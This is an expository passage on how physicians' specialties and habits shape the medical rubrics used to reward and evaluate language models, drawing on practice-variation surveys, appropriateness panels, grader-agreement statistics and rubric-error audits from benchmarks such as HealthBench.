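Practice variation studies count what happened to patients, which depends on more than doctors' opinions. An operation, for example, also requires a surgeon, a free theatre and the parents' consent. A rubric criterion depends only on its writer's opinion, so two doctors whose hospitals treat children very differently could write the same rubric.

Tonsillectomy shows how far practice can diverge from written standards. The Paradise criteria, agreed internationally since 1984, support surgery after seven episodes of tonsillitis in a year, five a year for two years or three a year for three years, and the Danish, Dutch, Scottish, British and American guidelines all build on them. Yet van Munster and colleagues found no evidence that better guidelines had reduced variation in the number of operations. Similarly, Bevan reports that the rate at which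 surgeons in England inserted grommets, small tubes that drain fluid from the middle ear, varied thirtyfold between areas in 2007–2010. National guidance from 2008 specified how long the fluid should have lasted and how much hearing the child should have lost before surgery.

Rubrics may therefore be more uniform than the care clinicians give, especially if rubric authors consult the same guideline. They won't be completely uniform, since Rutkow's surgeons disagreed even in a survey, where waiting lists and anxious parents couldn't influence them. His survey is the closest of these studies to rubric writing, but the surgeons only answered a yes-or-no question that someone else had chosen. A rubric author also decides which questions an answer must address.

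Wennberg's categories help predict where the choice of rubric author matters most. For effective care, it should matter little. Any competent author who considers eye examinations for a patient with diabetes will reward advice to have one. An author is more likely to overlook the examination than to disagree with it, and a second reader can correct the omission.

In preference-sensitive care, the choice of who writes the rubric determines which standard it rewards. Suppose a child has had four bouts of tonsillitis in the past year and none before. The Dutch guideline allows doctors to consider surgery after four to six bouts, while the Paradise criteria don't support it in this case. One competent author might give +5 for discussing an operation, and another might give +5 for advising the parents to wait. An author could instead reward an answer that explains both options and asks what matters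 to the family, but would still have to decide which options the answer should mention.

An author's standard is hardest to notice in supply-sensitive care. A doctor who has spent years in a hospital with plenty of specialists might write a criterion such as "recommends specialist review within two weeks", which looks like ordinary caution. There may be no trial or guideline to check the two weeks against, and a reviewer from the same hospital would probably approve the criterion.

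## Do specialists and generalists set different standards?

A man whose cancer is confined to the prostate can have surgery to remove the gland, radiotherapy to destroy the tumour, or watchful waiting, which means no treatment unless the cancer causes problems. Urologists perform the surgery and radiation oncologists give the radiotherapy, so the disease is a good test of whether doctors' standards depend on their specialty.

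### One cancer, two specialties

*Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (Fowler et al., 2000) reports a 1998 survey mailed to random samples of each specialty in the United States. Replies came from 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a moderately abnormal tumour and more than ten years to live, 93% of urologists preferred surgery. Radiation oncologists showed less preference for their own treatment for these men, and 72% considered surgery and external beam radiotherapy equivalent. For most tumour grades and blood test results, though, both groups were significantly more likely to recommend the treatment they deliver.

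Both groups said they gave patients similar estimates of complication risk, so different beliefs about side effects don't explain the gap. Salesmanship alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists*, a commentary on the survey, mentions a 1988 survey that asked specialists what they would choose if they had the disease themselves. Among urologists, 79% chose surgery, and among radiation oncologists, 92% chose radiotherapy.

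Later surveys found similar differences. For *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, Kim, Gross and colleagues wrote to 1,366 American specialists, and about half replied. Urologists were again more likely to recommend surgery, whatever the risk level of the cancer. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013) found that the two specialties also differ on whether to give radiotherapy after surgery.

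The preference appears in real consultations too. In a 2010–2014 trial, 108 men with localized prostate cancer each saw a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Of the urologists' recommendations, 79% were for surgery, and of the radiation oncologists', 68% were for radiotherapy. The two doctors agreed for only 33 of the men. Where they disagreed, the urologist more often recommended surgery and the radiation oncologist more often called both treatments equally suitable, the same pattern as in 1998.

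A urologist writing a rubric for this question might therefore give points for recommending surgery, and a radiation oncologist for presenting the two treatments as equals. If they checked each other's rubrics, they would find that difference but would be less likely to notice an omission they share. In 1998 neither specialty favoured watchful waiting, except for some men with a very favourable tumour and less than ten years to live. Michael Barry, the survey's principal investigator, suggested in AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000) that seeing both specialists might give a patient the most balanced view. Given these figures, a man who saw both could easily have heard no case for waiting.

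The PSA test screens for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen, a protein whose level in the blood can rise with the disease. According to AHRQ, almost all the specialists in the 1998 survey wanted family doctors to include the test in routine examinations of men aged 50 to 75. They disagreed only about men aged 80 and over, for whom 43% of radiation oncologists and 16% of urologists recommended routine testing.

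In the Relias Media commentary, Michael Rees described the family doctor's frustration at having to depend on the opinions of specialists who strongly favoured their own treatments. He cited an editorial by Wilt, who argued that nobody had conclusively shown that prostate cancer screening and treatment lengthened or improved lives. Wilt also argued that the only randomized trial comparing surgery with watchful waiting had found no difference in survival for up to 23 years. Several larger trials were still under way. So in 2000 a specialist and a sceptical generalist could have read the same literature and written opposing criteria, one rewarding a recommendation for PSA screening and the other penalizing it.

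### What happens when the panel changes

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of a doctor's specialty from the effect of the patients the doctor has in mind. Appropriateness panels come closer, because every member judges the same written cases. The panel receives a long list of "indications", each describing a kind of patient who might have a particular procedure. Members usually rate the procedure's appropriateness for each indication from 1 to 9, first alone and then again after learning the others' views.

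In *Appropriateness of cholecystectomy in the United Kingdom*, Scott and Black (1991) gave the same list of reasons for removing a gallbladder to two panels, one of only surgeons and one of a mix of the relevant specialties.

| | Surgeons only | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Indications rated appropriate | 29% | 13% |
| Indications rated inappropriate | 27% | 50% |

The surgeons approved more than twice as many reasons to operate. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) found the same tendency outside surgery, comparing a panel of nine chiropractors with a mixed panel of nine chiropractors and medical doctors on spinal manipulation for low back pain. Both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more willing to approve manipulation.

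With only one panel of each kind, a few unusual members could produce such a difference. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, avoided part of this problem by splitting a single nine-member panel after it had finished. The panel had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Over 782 indications, the three vascular surgeons gave an average appropriateness rating of 5.1 and the other six physicians 4.5. Their average ratings of whether surgery was necessary were 6.8 and 5.8.

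Herrin and colleagues also compared the panel's ratings with guidelines from vascular surgery societies. The surgeons on the panel agreed with those guidelines more than the other panelists did, and this split explained why the panel's overall ratings differed so markedly from the guidelines. A developer who tells rubric authors to follow the relevant society's guideline may therefore build that specialty's preference into the rubric, even if no specialist writes a criterion.

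Physicians' standards can vary with the procedures they perform and where they work, as well as with their specialty. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 American internists, family practitioners and cardiologists about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For complicated cases, cardiologists rated it more appropriate than primary care physicians did. For uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures gave higher ratings than both primary care physicians and cardiologists who didn't. Also in uncomplicated cases, physicians at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery favoured angiography more than physicians elsewhere. So listing a rubric author only as a "cardiologist" leaves out useful information about whether they perform invasive procedures and what kind of hospital they work in.

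Groups can differ significantly in their ratings and still broadly agree on most cases. In the same study, a panel of nine experts also rated the 20 indications, and its median was within one point of the surveyed physicians' median for 17 of them.

The largest experiment, *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), had 346 participants in 20 groups, recruited from national lists of general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals in England. Some groups contained only GPs and others mixed the two professions. Participants rated four treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome across 64 scenarios. For back pain, the researchers estimated that GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants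 about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex made smaller differences, which the researchers considered unlikely to matter except at the margin.

However, adding mental health professionals to a group did not significantly change its median rating, because GPs in mixed groups gave much the same ratings as GPs in GP-only groups. This is the best evidence that changing a group's members does not always change its standard. The analysis is also better than most. Carpenter and colleagues point out that earlier studies often treated hundreds of ratings by the same few people as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. But fewer than 7% of the people they invited took part, and the treatments were mostly talking therapies that few GPs would deliver themselves.

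*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 comparisons of individuals within groups and 30 comparisons between groups. It found that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. There was little general evidence that any participant characteristic other than specialty affected judgments, and nationality showed no clear pattern.

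The review also found that people whose work will be judged by performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than other people are. In *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, Campbell and colleagues (1999) had British health managers and family physicians rate 240 possible indicators of good primary care, and the managers gave significantly higher ratings. Family doctors may be similarly wary of a rubric that requires a long list of checks in every consultation, since they know how much of a ten-minute appointment each check takes.

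### Who has the better case?

None of these comparisons shows that the people who perform a procedure overrate it. They may know better than anyone else which patients benefit. A neurologist has seen patients whose headaches turned out to be caused by a tumour after someone else had sent them home with painkillers, and she is likely to hear of a new trial in her field before a family doctor does. Rubrics need that knowledge, because a response earns no points for warning of a danger that no rubric author thought of.

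Generalists have the advantage of knowing how common serious illness is among the patients who come to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of headache has a serious cause in 50 of every 1,000 patients at a neurology clinic, where other doctors have already filtered the cases, and in 1 of every 1,000 in general practice. Suppose also that a scan detects 90% of serious causes and raises a false alarm in 10% of patients without one.

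| Per 1,000 patients scanned | Neurology clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious causes found | 45 | about 1 |
| False alarms | 95 | about 100 |
| Chance that an abnormal scan means serious disease | 32% | 0.9% |

A neurologist and a family doctor can disagree about headaches and both be right about their own patients. The family doctor also sees what follows a false alarm, such as further tests and weeks of worry, often in someone whose diabetes and heart disease were more serious than the headache.

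Specialists don't always know the evidence better, either. In the 16 English groups that met in person, ratings agreed with the research evidence in 51% of scenarios, and GP-only groups were more likely to agree with it than mixed groups were.

For questions from the public, the generalist's figures are probably the better starting point, since no one has screened the people who type symptoms into a chatbot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* used a language model to sort the benchmark's conversations by specialty, and 41% were assigned to family medicine or internal medicine. But a chatbot often gets one message and no follow-up, while a family doctor can examine the patient and ask her to come back, which is an argument for adopting some of the specialist's caution.

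### Two rubrics for one headache

In this constructed example, a 52-year-old tells a chatbot they have had a dull headache most afternoons for two months, they never used to get headaches, and ibuprofen helps. They ask what to do. A neurologist and a family doctor each write a rubric. The weights are invented and follow no guideline. A dash means the rubric's author did not include that criterion.

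| Criterion | Neurologist | Family doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need emergency care | +6 | +6 |
| Asks about jaw pain, a tender scalp and changes in vision | +6 | – |
| Recommends a brain scan | +5 | −5 |
| Recommends an appointment with a neurologist | +3 | – |
| Asks how often the user takes ibuprofen | – | +5 |
| Recommends an appointment with a family doctor | – | +5 |
| States that the headache is probably harmless | −4 | +4 |

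The neurologist asks about the jaw and scalp because a new headache after 50 can be a sign of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The family doctor asks about ibuprofen because taking painkillers frequently can cause headaches. Each rubric offers 20 positive points.

Suppose Answer A does everything the neurologist wants and nothing else, and Answer B does the same for the family doctor. Answer C lists the emergency symptoms, asks both sets of questions and recommends seeing a family doctor, but doesn't suggest a scan or offer reassurance.

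| Answer | Neurologist's score | Family doctor's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/20 = 1.0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.525 |
| B | 2/20 = 0.1 | 20/20 = 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 12/20 = 0.6 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 0.7 |

Training on the neurologist's rubric favours A, and training on the family doctor's favours B. If these three answers were the whole GRPO group, C's advantage would be only about +0.09 under the neurologist's rubric and +0.45 under the family doctor's. Averaging the two scores ranks C first, although neither author had that answer in mind.

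The authors contradict each other on only two criteria, the scan and the reassurance. The other four differences are omissions, which a reviewer from the other specialty could correct in minutes. To settle the scan criterion, someone would still have to decide which patients the model is meant to serve.

### What rubric studies have tested

Research on medical rubrics has mostly looked for specialty effects in grading. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect from physicians grading within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty and called the test underpowered.

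In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had physicians grade language models' work from the standpoint of particular specialties. The models wrote second opinions on difficult published cases, each from the standpoint of one specialty, and then combined them into a joint report. Six physicians, each with expertise in several neighbouring specialties, rated the results for 110 cases, and each case received ratings from the standpoint of three specialties. Every rater used the same eight criteria, such as safety and the quality of the differential diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 3. A cardiologist could give a treatment plan a 3 for management and a surgeon could give it a 1, but neither could add a criterion.

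Neither study had specialists and generalists write separate rubrics for the same questions, so neither measures the difference in the headache example. A developer could test for it by collecting such rubrics and scoring the same answers with each one. If a neurologist's and a generalist's rubrics ranked the answers no more differently than two neurologists' rubrics did, specialty would matter little for those questions. Including neurologists who rarely order scans would help separate the effect of specialty from the effect of habit, as Ayanian's comparison did for cardiologists.

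## Do experts agree on which criteria belong on a rubric?

When the two doctors in the headache example wrote their own rubrics, the neurologist gave 6 points for asking about jaw pain, and the family doctor left it out. But whether they agree about this criterion depends on how a researcher asks. If both mark whether a chatbot's answer asks about jaw pain, they will almost always agree. If the researcher shows the family doctor the criterion and asks whether it belongs on a rubric, she will probably say yes, because it's a sensible, harmless question.

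The first test measures grading agreement, or how often experts agree that a given answer meets a given criterion. The second measures acceptance, or how often an expert approves a criterion someone else wrote. The third measures overlap, or the share of criteria that two experts both write without seeing each other's lists. Acceptance and overlap are both forms of inclusion agreement, which is agreement that a criterion belongs on the rubric. Overlap better indicates how much a rubric would change with a different author, but medical rubric projects mostly report grading agreement and acceptance.

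### Marking the same answer

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* is the most detailed study of grading agreement. It analyzes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked why these marks vary. If a mark counts as 1 for met and 0 for not met, a statistical model can divide the variance in the marks into a part due to some physicians being more lenient than others, a part due to some criteria being harder to meet, and a residual that neither explains.

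| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The paper attributes the residual to noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases. But the statistical model has no term for the answer, so the residual also includes differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. The two can be separated roughly. When two physicians mark the same case, the average variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. That is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18, and leniency accounts for very little of it. The rest of the residual, about a fifth of the total variance, comes from differences between answers. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component, but the residual's 81.8% share overstates it.

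Knowing the criterion helps predict whether an answer will pass, but the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement among physicians, depending on the method. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, since nearly unanimous marks leave little room for disagreement.

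Missing information was the strongest predictor that didn't depend on the marks. Physicians in a separate exercise had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which graders split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of a split (splits divided by non-splits) were 2.55 times higher when information was missing than when there was no uncertainty. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

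The middle row shows why agreement on grading is a poor substitute for agreement on which criteria to include. Two authors are especially likely to write different criteria when the medical evidence is unsettled, yet graders disagreed no more often in those cases than when nothing was uncertain. Graders can apply a finished criterion without taking a side in the medical debate.

The study has other limits. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, so most splits are one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish a physician's settled view from a one-time lapse. The judgments cover only 34 criteria, some with identical wording, and all are consensus criteria that several physicians had already agreed on. The study includes none of the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

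Other projects also find moderate to high grading agreement. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' scores from seven studies. Agreement ranged from 67% on a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning to 95% on a set of questions about managing patients. Both figures count two scores as agreeing if they differ by no more than a tenth of the scale.

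The two groups of graders for *ClinConsensus* each made 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers. When agreement was low, the answers were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. One physician may give credit for the implied advice while another requires it to be stated.

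### Approving a finished list

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed data on how clinicians edit rubrics. The researchers trained small models to advise on the care of hospital patients. They split each patient's record at a point during the stay. A language model given both parts wrote a question about the next decision, a reference answer and a weighted rubric. The model in training was given only the first part, and its rubric score served as the reward.

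Four board-certified physicians then checked a sample of the rubrics. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed spine cases, and two family-medicine clinicians reviewed obesity cases. They could mark criteria as unsuitable, rewrite them, add new ones or reorder the list.

| | Spine cases | Obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria reviewed | 1,136 | 1,360 |
| Marked not relevant | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Modified | 3.4% | 0% |
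| Added | 2.7% | 0% |

(The counts include a criterion once for each physician who reviewed it.)

The experts rejected criteria much more often than they added them. The surgeons added about 31 criteria in total, or one for every three or four rubrics if their rubrics had the study's average of about 11 criteria. The family-medicine clinicians added none.

The simplest explanation is that the drafts were good. The language model had information on what had happened to each patient, which a physician writing a rubric normally wouldn't have. The reviewers also did more than approve the drafts, since both pairs often reordered the criteria by importance.

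But the clinicians' written comments suggest that they held views they didn't add to the rubrics. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers because missing something could amount to negligence. The family-medicine clinicians wanted the answer first and thought that long lists of tests were unwise when resources are limited. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's, and in a blind comparison the surgeons preferred them 85.6% of the time and the family-medicine clinicians 48.0%. A family doctor with these views might well have written a criterion that penalizes needless tests if she had started from scratch. Yet when given a finished list, neither family-medicine clinician added or reworded any criteria, so they could only have expressed a preference for fewer tests by rejecting or reordering the existing ones.

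We would expect this from anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to whatever starting point they have seen. A reviewer reads each criterion in turn and asks herself whether it is reasonable. The task never requires her to imagine what a good answer would contain, so she can easily miss omissions.

Hisada and colleagues had two physicians review each Japanese rubric, partly in case the language model's draft had anchored the specialist who edited it. The reviewers flagged 14.1% of the criteria that the specialist had left as a plain translation and 5.0% of those adopted from the model's draft, so they did distinguish between criteria to some extent. But they were also given a finished list, which may have anchored them too.

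The differences between the spine and obesity cases might also come from the cases rather than the doctors. The two pairs of physicians reviewed no cases in common, so the data can't separate the effect of the cases from that of the doctors.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

The two Japanese reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but Hisada and colleagues also report that Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

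kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would if each had given the same number of approvals at random.

Both reviewers approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and at least one reviewer flagged each of the other 65. Their agreement rate was 93.7%, or 956 criteria, so there was only one criterion that both flagged. The table divides the other 64 flags evenly between the two reviewers, which is an assumption.

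| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 955 | 32 | 987 |
| First reviewer flags | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 987 | 33 | 1,020 |

Each reviewer approved 987 of 1,020 criteria, or 96.8%. If they had approved that many at random, they would both have approved a criterion 93.6% of the time and both flagged one 0.1% of the time. Chance agreement is thus 93.7%, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is −0.002. Dividing the 64 flags unevenly between the reviewers would barely change this result.

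Kappa is this low because the reviewers approved so many of the criteria. If they had approved only half, the same 93.7% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.87. This effect, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox, is a reason not to treat a low kappa as proof of poor reviewing.

The reviewers agreed that most criteria were acceptable, but the low kappa reflects how rarely they agreed on which ones weren't. When one reviewer flagged a criterion, the other flagged it only about 3% of the time. If only one of them had checked the rubrics, the choice of reviewer would have decided which criteria came up for correction.

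The same correction for chance also changes comparisons of grading agreement. Physicians in the Japanese project agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. They marked just under half of the criteria as met, so chance agreement was close to 50%. HealthBench's physicians agreed slightly more often, on 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met. Chance agreement was therefore about 65%, and kappa works out to about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders.

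Nagar and colleagues report kappas of 0.749 for the two surgeons and 0.658 for the two family-medicine clinicians alongside the rubric edits. Both values are well above chance, but kappa can't correct for anchoring, and two people may agree only because they started from the same draft. We can't tell from either kappa whether the physicians would have written similar rubrics themselves.

### What physicians leave out of their own answers

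A physician who answers a patient's question without seeing the rubric shows what she thinks is worth mentioning, so her answer gives some indirect evidence of whether she agrees with the rubric's criteria. *ClinConsensus* collected such answers to set a passing mark for its benchmark, asking physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to respond to 285 randomly chosen cases. A separate group of physicians scored the answers against the benchmark's rubrics. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria, or 33.96%. The median answer met nine of its 30 criteria, and the middle half met between six and 14.

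So a typical answer from one physician left out about two thirds of what another physician had asked for. Disagreement is only one of several explanations for this gap.

A doctor may mention only five things because a patient won't remember 15. The rubrics also include general criteria on communication, disclaimers and compliance with regulations. A doctor might leave these out because they seem too obvious to write down, but still approve them on a rubric.

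Another explanation is effort, since most of the physicians who wrote and scored answers were residents (80 of 135) and the cases can be long and difficult. A resident may also not know what a specialist would add.

The rubrics themselves may be too demanding. Each had to contain exactly 30 criteria. A pilot suggested that most cases needed between 28 and 32, but an author who ran out of important points at 20 still had to add ten more. The benchmark's creators also dropped cases on which language models scored above 50%. This left cases with criteria that answers tend to miss, and it probably lowered the physicians' scores too.

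The Chinese benchmark *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) helps test the effect of effort. It uses 5,620 real online consultations from JD Health's internet hospital, each including images sent by the patient. A language model drafted a rubric for each consultation, and physicians requested changes over three rounds. The rubrics have between three and 19 criteria.

On a sample of 200 consultations, the doctors' original replies scored 50.33%. They had written these under a length limit, and doctors on the platform are expected to reply within about 20 seconds. Zhou and colleagues then asked physicians to answer the same consultations with ample time and any reference material they wanted. These answers scored 60.07%, compared with 50.66% for the best language model.

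More time and better resources therefore added almost ten points, which supports the effort explanation. But the physicians still scored about 40 points below a full score. Brevity is a weaker explanation because the rubrics include limits on length. The original replies also had an advantage, since the language model that drafted the rubrics had them as input. Physicians later removed or revised criteria that were too specific to those replies.

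Some of the shortfall may come from strict automated grading. When physicians and the benchmark's usual automated grader marked the same answers from a language model, the physicians gave 59.5% and the grader gave 52.0%. If the grader was equally strict with the physicians' answers, that would account for about seven of the missing 40 points. Strict automated grading can't explain the low scores in *ClinConsensus*, where physicians marked the answers.

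The two benchmarks' percentages aren't directly comparable. *ClinConsensus* weights every criterion equally, whereas *MedRealMM* uses weights from −20 to +20 and subtracts points for faults. A score of 60% in *MedRealMM* could mean that an answer missed 40% of the desirable points, or that it covered most of them but made one serious error.

Effort explains part of the gap between physicians' answers and physicians' rubrics, but probably not all of it. To measure how much of the rest is disagreement, a follow-up to *ClinConsensus* could show its physicians the 5,646 criteria that the answers didn't meet. If the physicians said they had forgotten most of them or left them out for space, the low score would be weak evidence that standards differ. If they rejected many of them as unnecessary or wrong, a rubric's content would depend heavily on who wrote it. This test would still involve some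 anchoring, because the physicians would again be reading finished criteria.

### Two lists for one question

A direct measure of overlap would compare rubrics that two authors wrote separately. If one physician writes 12 criteria for a question, another writes 10, and five match, the two lists contain 12 + 10 − 5 = 17 different criteria. The overlap is then 5/17, or 29%.

The same numbers give an estimate of how many criteria neither author thought of. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later counts how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the first author's 12 criteria are the marked fish. The second author found five of the 12, or 42%. If she also found 42% of all the criteria a competent physician might write, her ten criteria are 42% of the total:

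possible criteria = (12 × 10) ÷ 5 = 24

The two authors wrote 17 of these, which leaves seven that neither included.

The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that the question has a fixed set of reasonable criteria, that both authors draw on it, and that each chooses independently of the other. Two cardiologists from the same hospital will think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A neurologist and a family doctor may each concentrate on what the other ignores, which makes it too high. The method also assumes that all criteria are equally easy to think of, but almost everyone lists emergency symptoms, while only a few authors would think of a rare drug interaction, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

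Someone also has to decide which criteria match. One author might write "lists symptoms that need emergency care" where another writes separate criteria for sudden onset, fever and weakness. A stricter or more generous reading could easily change the number of matches by one:

| Matching criteria | Overlap | Estimated possible criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/18 = 22% | 30 |
| 5 | 5/17 = 29% | 24 |
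| 6 | 6/16 = 38% | 20 |

Chance adds further uncertainty. With five matches, standard formulas allow any total from 17 to about 32, so an estimate from a single pair of rubrics is useful only when averaged with estimates from many other questions.

Two experts can write criteria on the same subject and still disagree, because one may reward what the other penalizes. Hisada and colleagues found a contradictory HealthBench rubric for a user who was breastfeeding, taking the antidepressant sertraline and feeling groggy. It gave +7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose, and −10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist. It also gave +5 for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and −9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. If Hisada and colleagues are right that these criteria came from different physicians, the physicians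 noticed the same two issues and reached opposite conclusions on both. A simple count of shared topics would have recorded two matches. This single case was chosen to illustrate a defect, so it doesn't show how often experts contradict each other.

### A study with independent authors

None of the projects above set out to compare separately written rubrics for the same case. Hisada and colleagues considered having several physicians write criteria independently but decided against it because of the cost and the risk of contradictions. That decision is reasonable when the aim is a usable rubric, but a study of how rubrics vary with their authors would need to count those contradictions.

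Such a study could take 100 conversations, including some where guidelines are clear and some where doctors are known to disagree. Four physicians would each write a rubric for every conversation without seeing a draft, a bank of general criteria or one another's work. At an hour per rubric, this would take 400 hours, less than two thirds of the time Lyu and colleagues' physicians spent on their training data.

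Other physicians would then match the criteria without knowing who wrote them. For each pair of rubrics, they would record where the two agreed, where they contradicted each other, and where one covered a point the other omitted. Some of the original physicians would also write their rubrics again several months later. If one physician's two rubrics overlapped by only 40%, an overlap of 35% between physicians would mostly reflect each physician's own inconsistency.

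Next, each author would see the criteria that only the others had written and mark them as essential, optional or wrong. This would distinguish criteria the author had overlooked from those the author disagreed with. The researchers could include a few clearly wrong criteria to check whether the authors were approving whatever they read. They could also measure anchoring directly by giving another group of physicians a language model's draft to edit and comparing the results with the rubrics written from scratch.

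The last step would be to score the same group of answers with all four rubrics and calculate each answer's advantage under each rubric, as in GRPO. Rubrics that share few criteria can still favour the same answers, perhaps because a thorough answer does well on both, and a disagreement about a single scan can push training in opposite directions even when two rubrics share nearly all their criteria. The proportion of answers whose advantage changes sign between rubrics would show how often the choice of author changes what the model learns.

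## What does a consensus procedure change?

If four physicians write four different rubrics for one question, the developer still needs a single reward. The developer can use one physician's rubric unchanged, ask other physicians to review it, or have a panel decide on each criterion under a fixed rule.

HealthBench mixes these methods. Individual physicians wrote most of its criteria, and each of those criteria applies to one conversation. Several physicians agreed on its 34 consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, report that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one consensus criterion with a positive weight.

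Three or more physicians adjudicated each HealthBench Professional rubric over three phases. According to *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on this benchmark, the benchmark's 525 cases come from an initial pool of 15,079 clinician conversations. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares 1,135 of the benchmark's criteria with clinical practice guidelines. A language model made the comparisons, and the researchers checked them by hand.

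| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline has nothing on it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the 985 clinical criteria, or 86% after the researchers allow for errors. The physicians may have had good reasons for the 28 contradictions, such as an outdated guideline, but their agreement on a criterion doesn't guarantee that it matches a guideline. We also can't tell how much the adjudication helped without the same audit of HealthBench's single-author criteria.

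### Errors a second reader can catch

When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, their physicians found many errors that had nothing to do with Japan.

| Defect | Original criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted sign | −8 for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line | Changed to +8 |
| Inverted wording | +10 for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines | "Incorrectly" became "correctly" |
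| Unfinished text | −7 for "Uses heavily technical terms like." | "Uses overly technical terms" |
| Duplicate | +9 for advising medical care for persistent leg cramps, and −9 for failing to advise it | Deleted the −9 criterion |
| Contradiction | +7 for listing health screenings the user hadn't asked about, while other criteria penalized straying from the question | Rewrote the +7 criterion to stay within the question |

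In a rubric reward, the inverted sign would train the model to leave out first-aid advice.

Duplicates are harder to notice because each criterion looks sensible by itself. Ravichandran and colleagues give four criteria for a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, who is still bleeding after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user at the start to call for help and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also earns 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. An answer that covers only fluids scores −3 out of 25, or −0.12, and adding the call for help raises this to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. Without the −10 criterion, the first answer would score 0.28, so the duplicate doubles the gap between the two answers from 0.40 to 0.80. A physician might want that much emphasis in an emergency, but a reader who looks only at the +10 criterion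 would underestimate it.

Some contradictions are hard to resolve. The sertraline rubric gave +7 and −10 for similar advice on changing doses, and −8 for suggesting that such changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first. An answer could therefore lose points both for leaving out the psychiatrist and for insisting on a consultation.

The language model that drafted the Japanese version flagged this conflict, but the specialist adopted its draft anyway. One of the two later reviewers then objected that patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse, and the team changed the +7 to −10. The rubric's other contradiction, over caffeine, needed only more precise wording, so the physicians specified an amount, 200 to 300 milligrams a day, that has little effect on breast milk. The conflict over doses required someone to choose a side, and the physician who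 had written the +7 criterion had no part in that choice.

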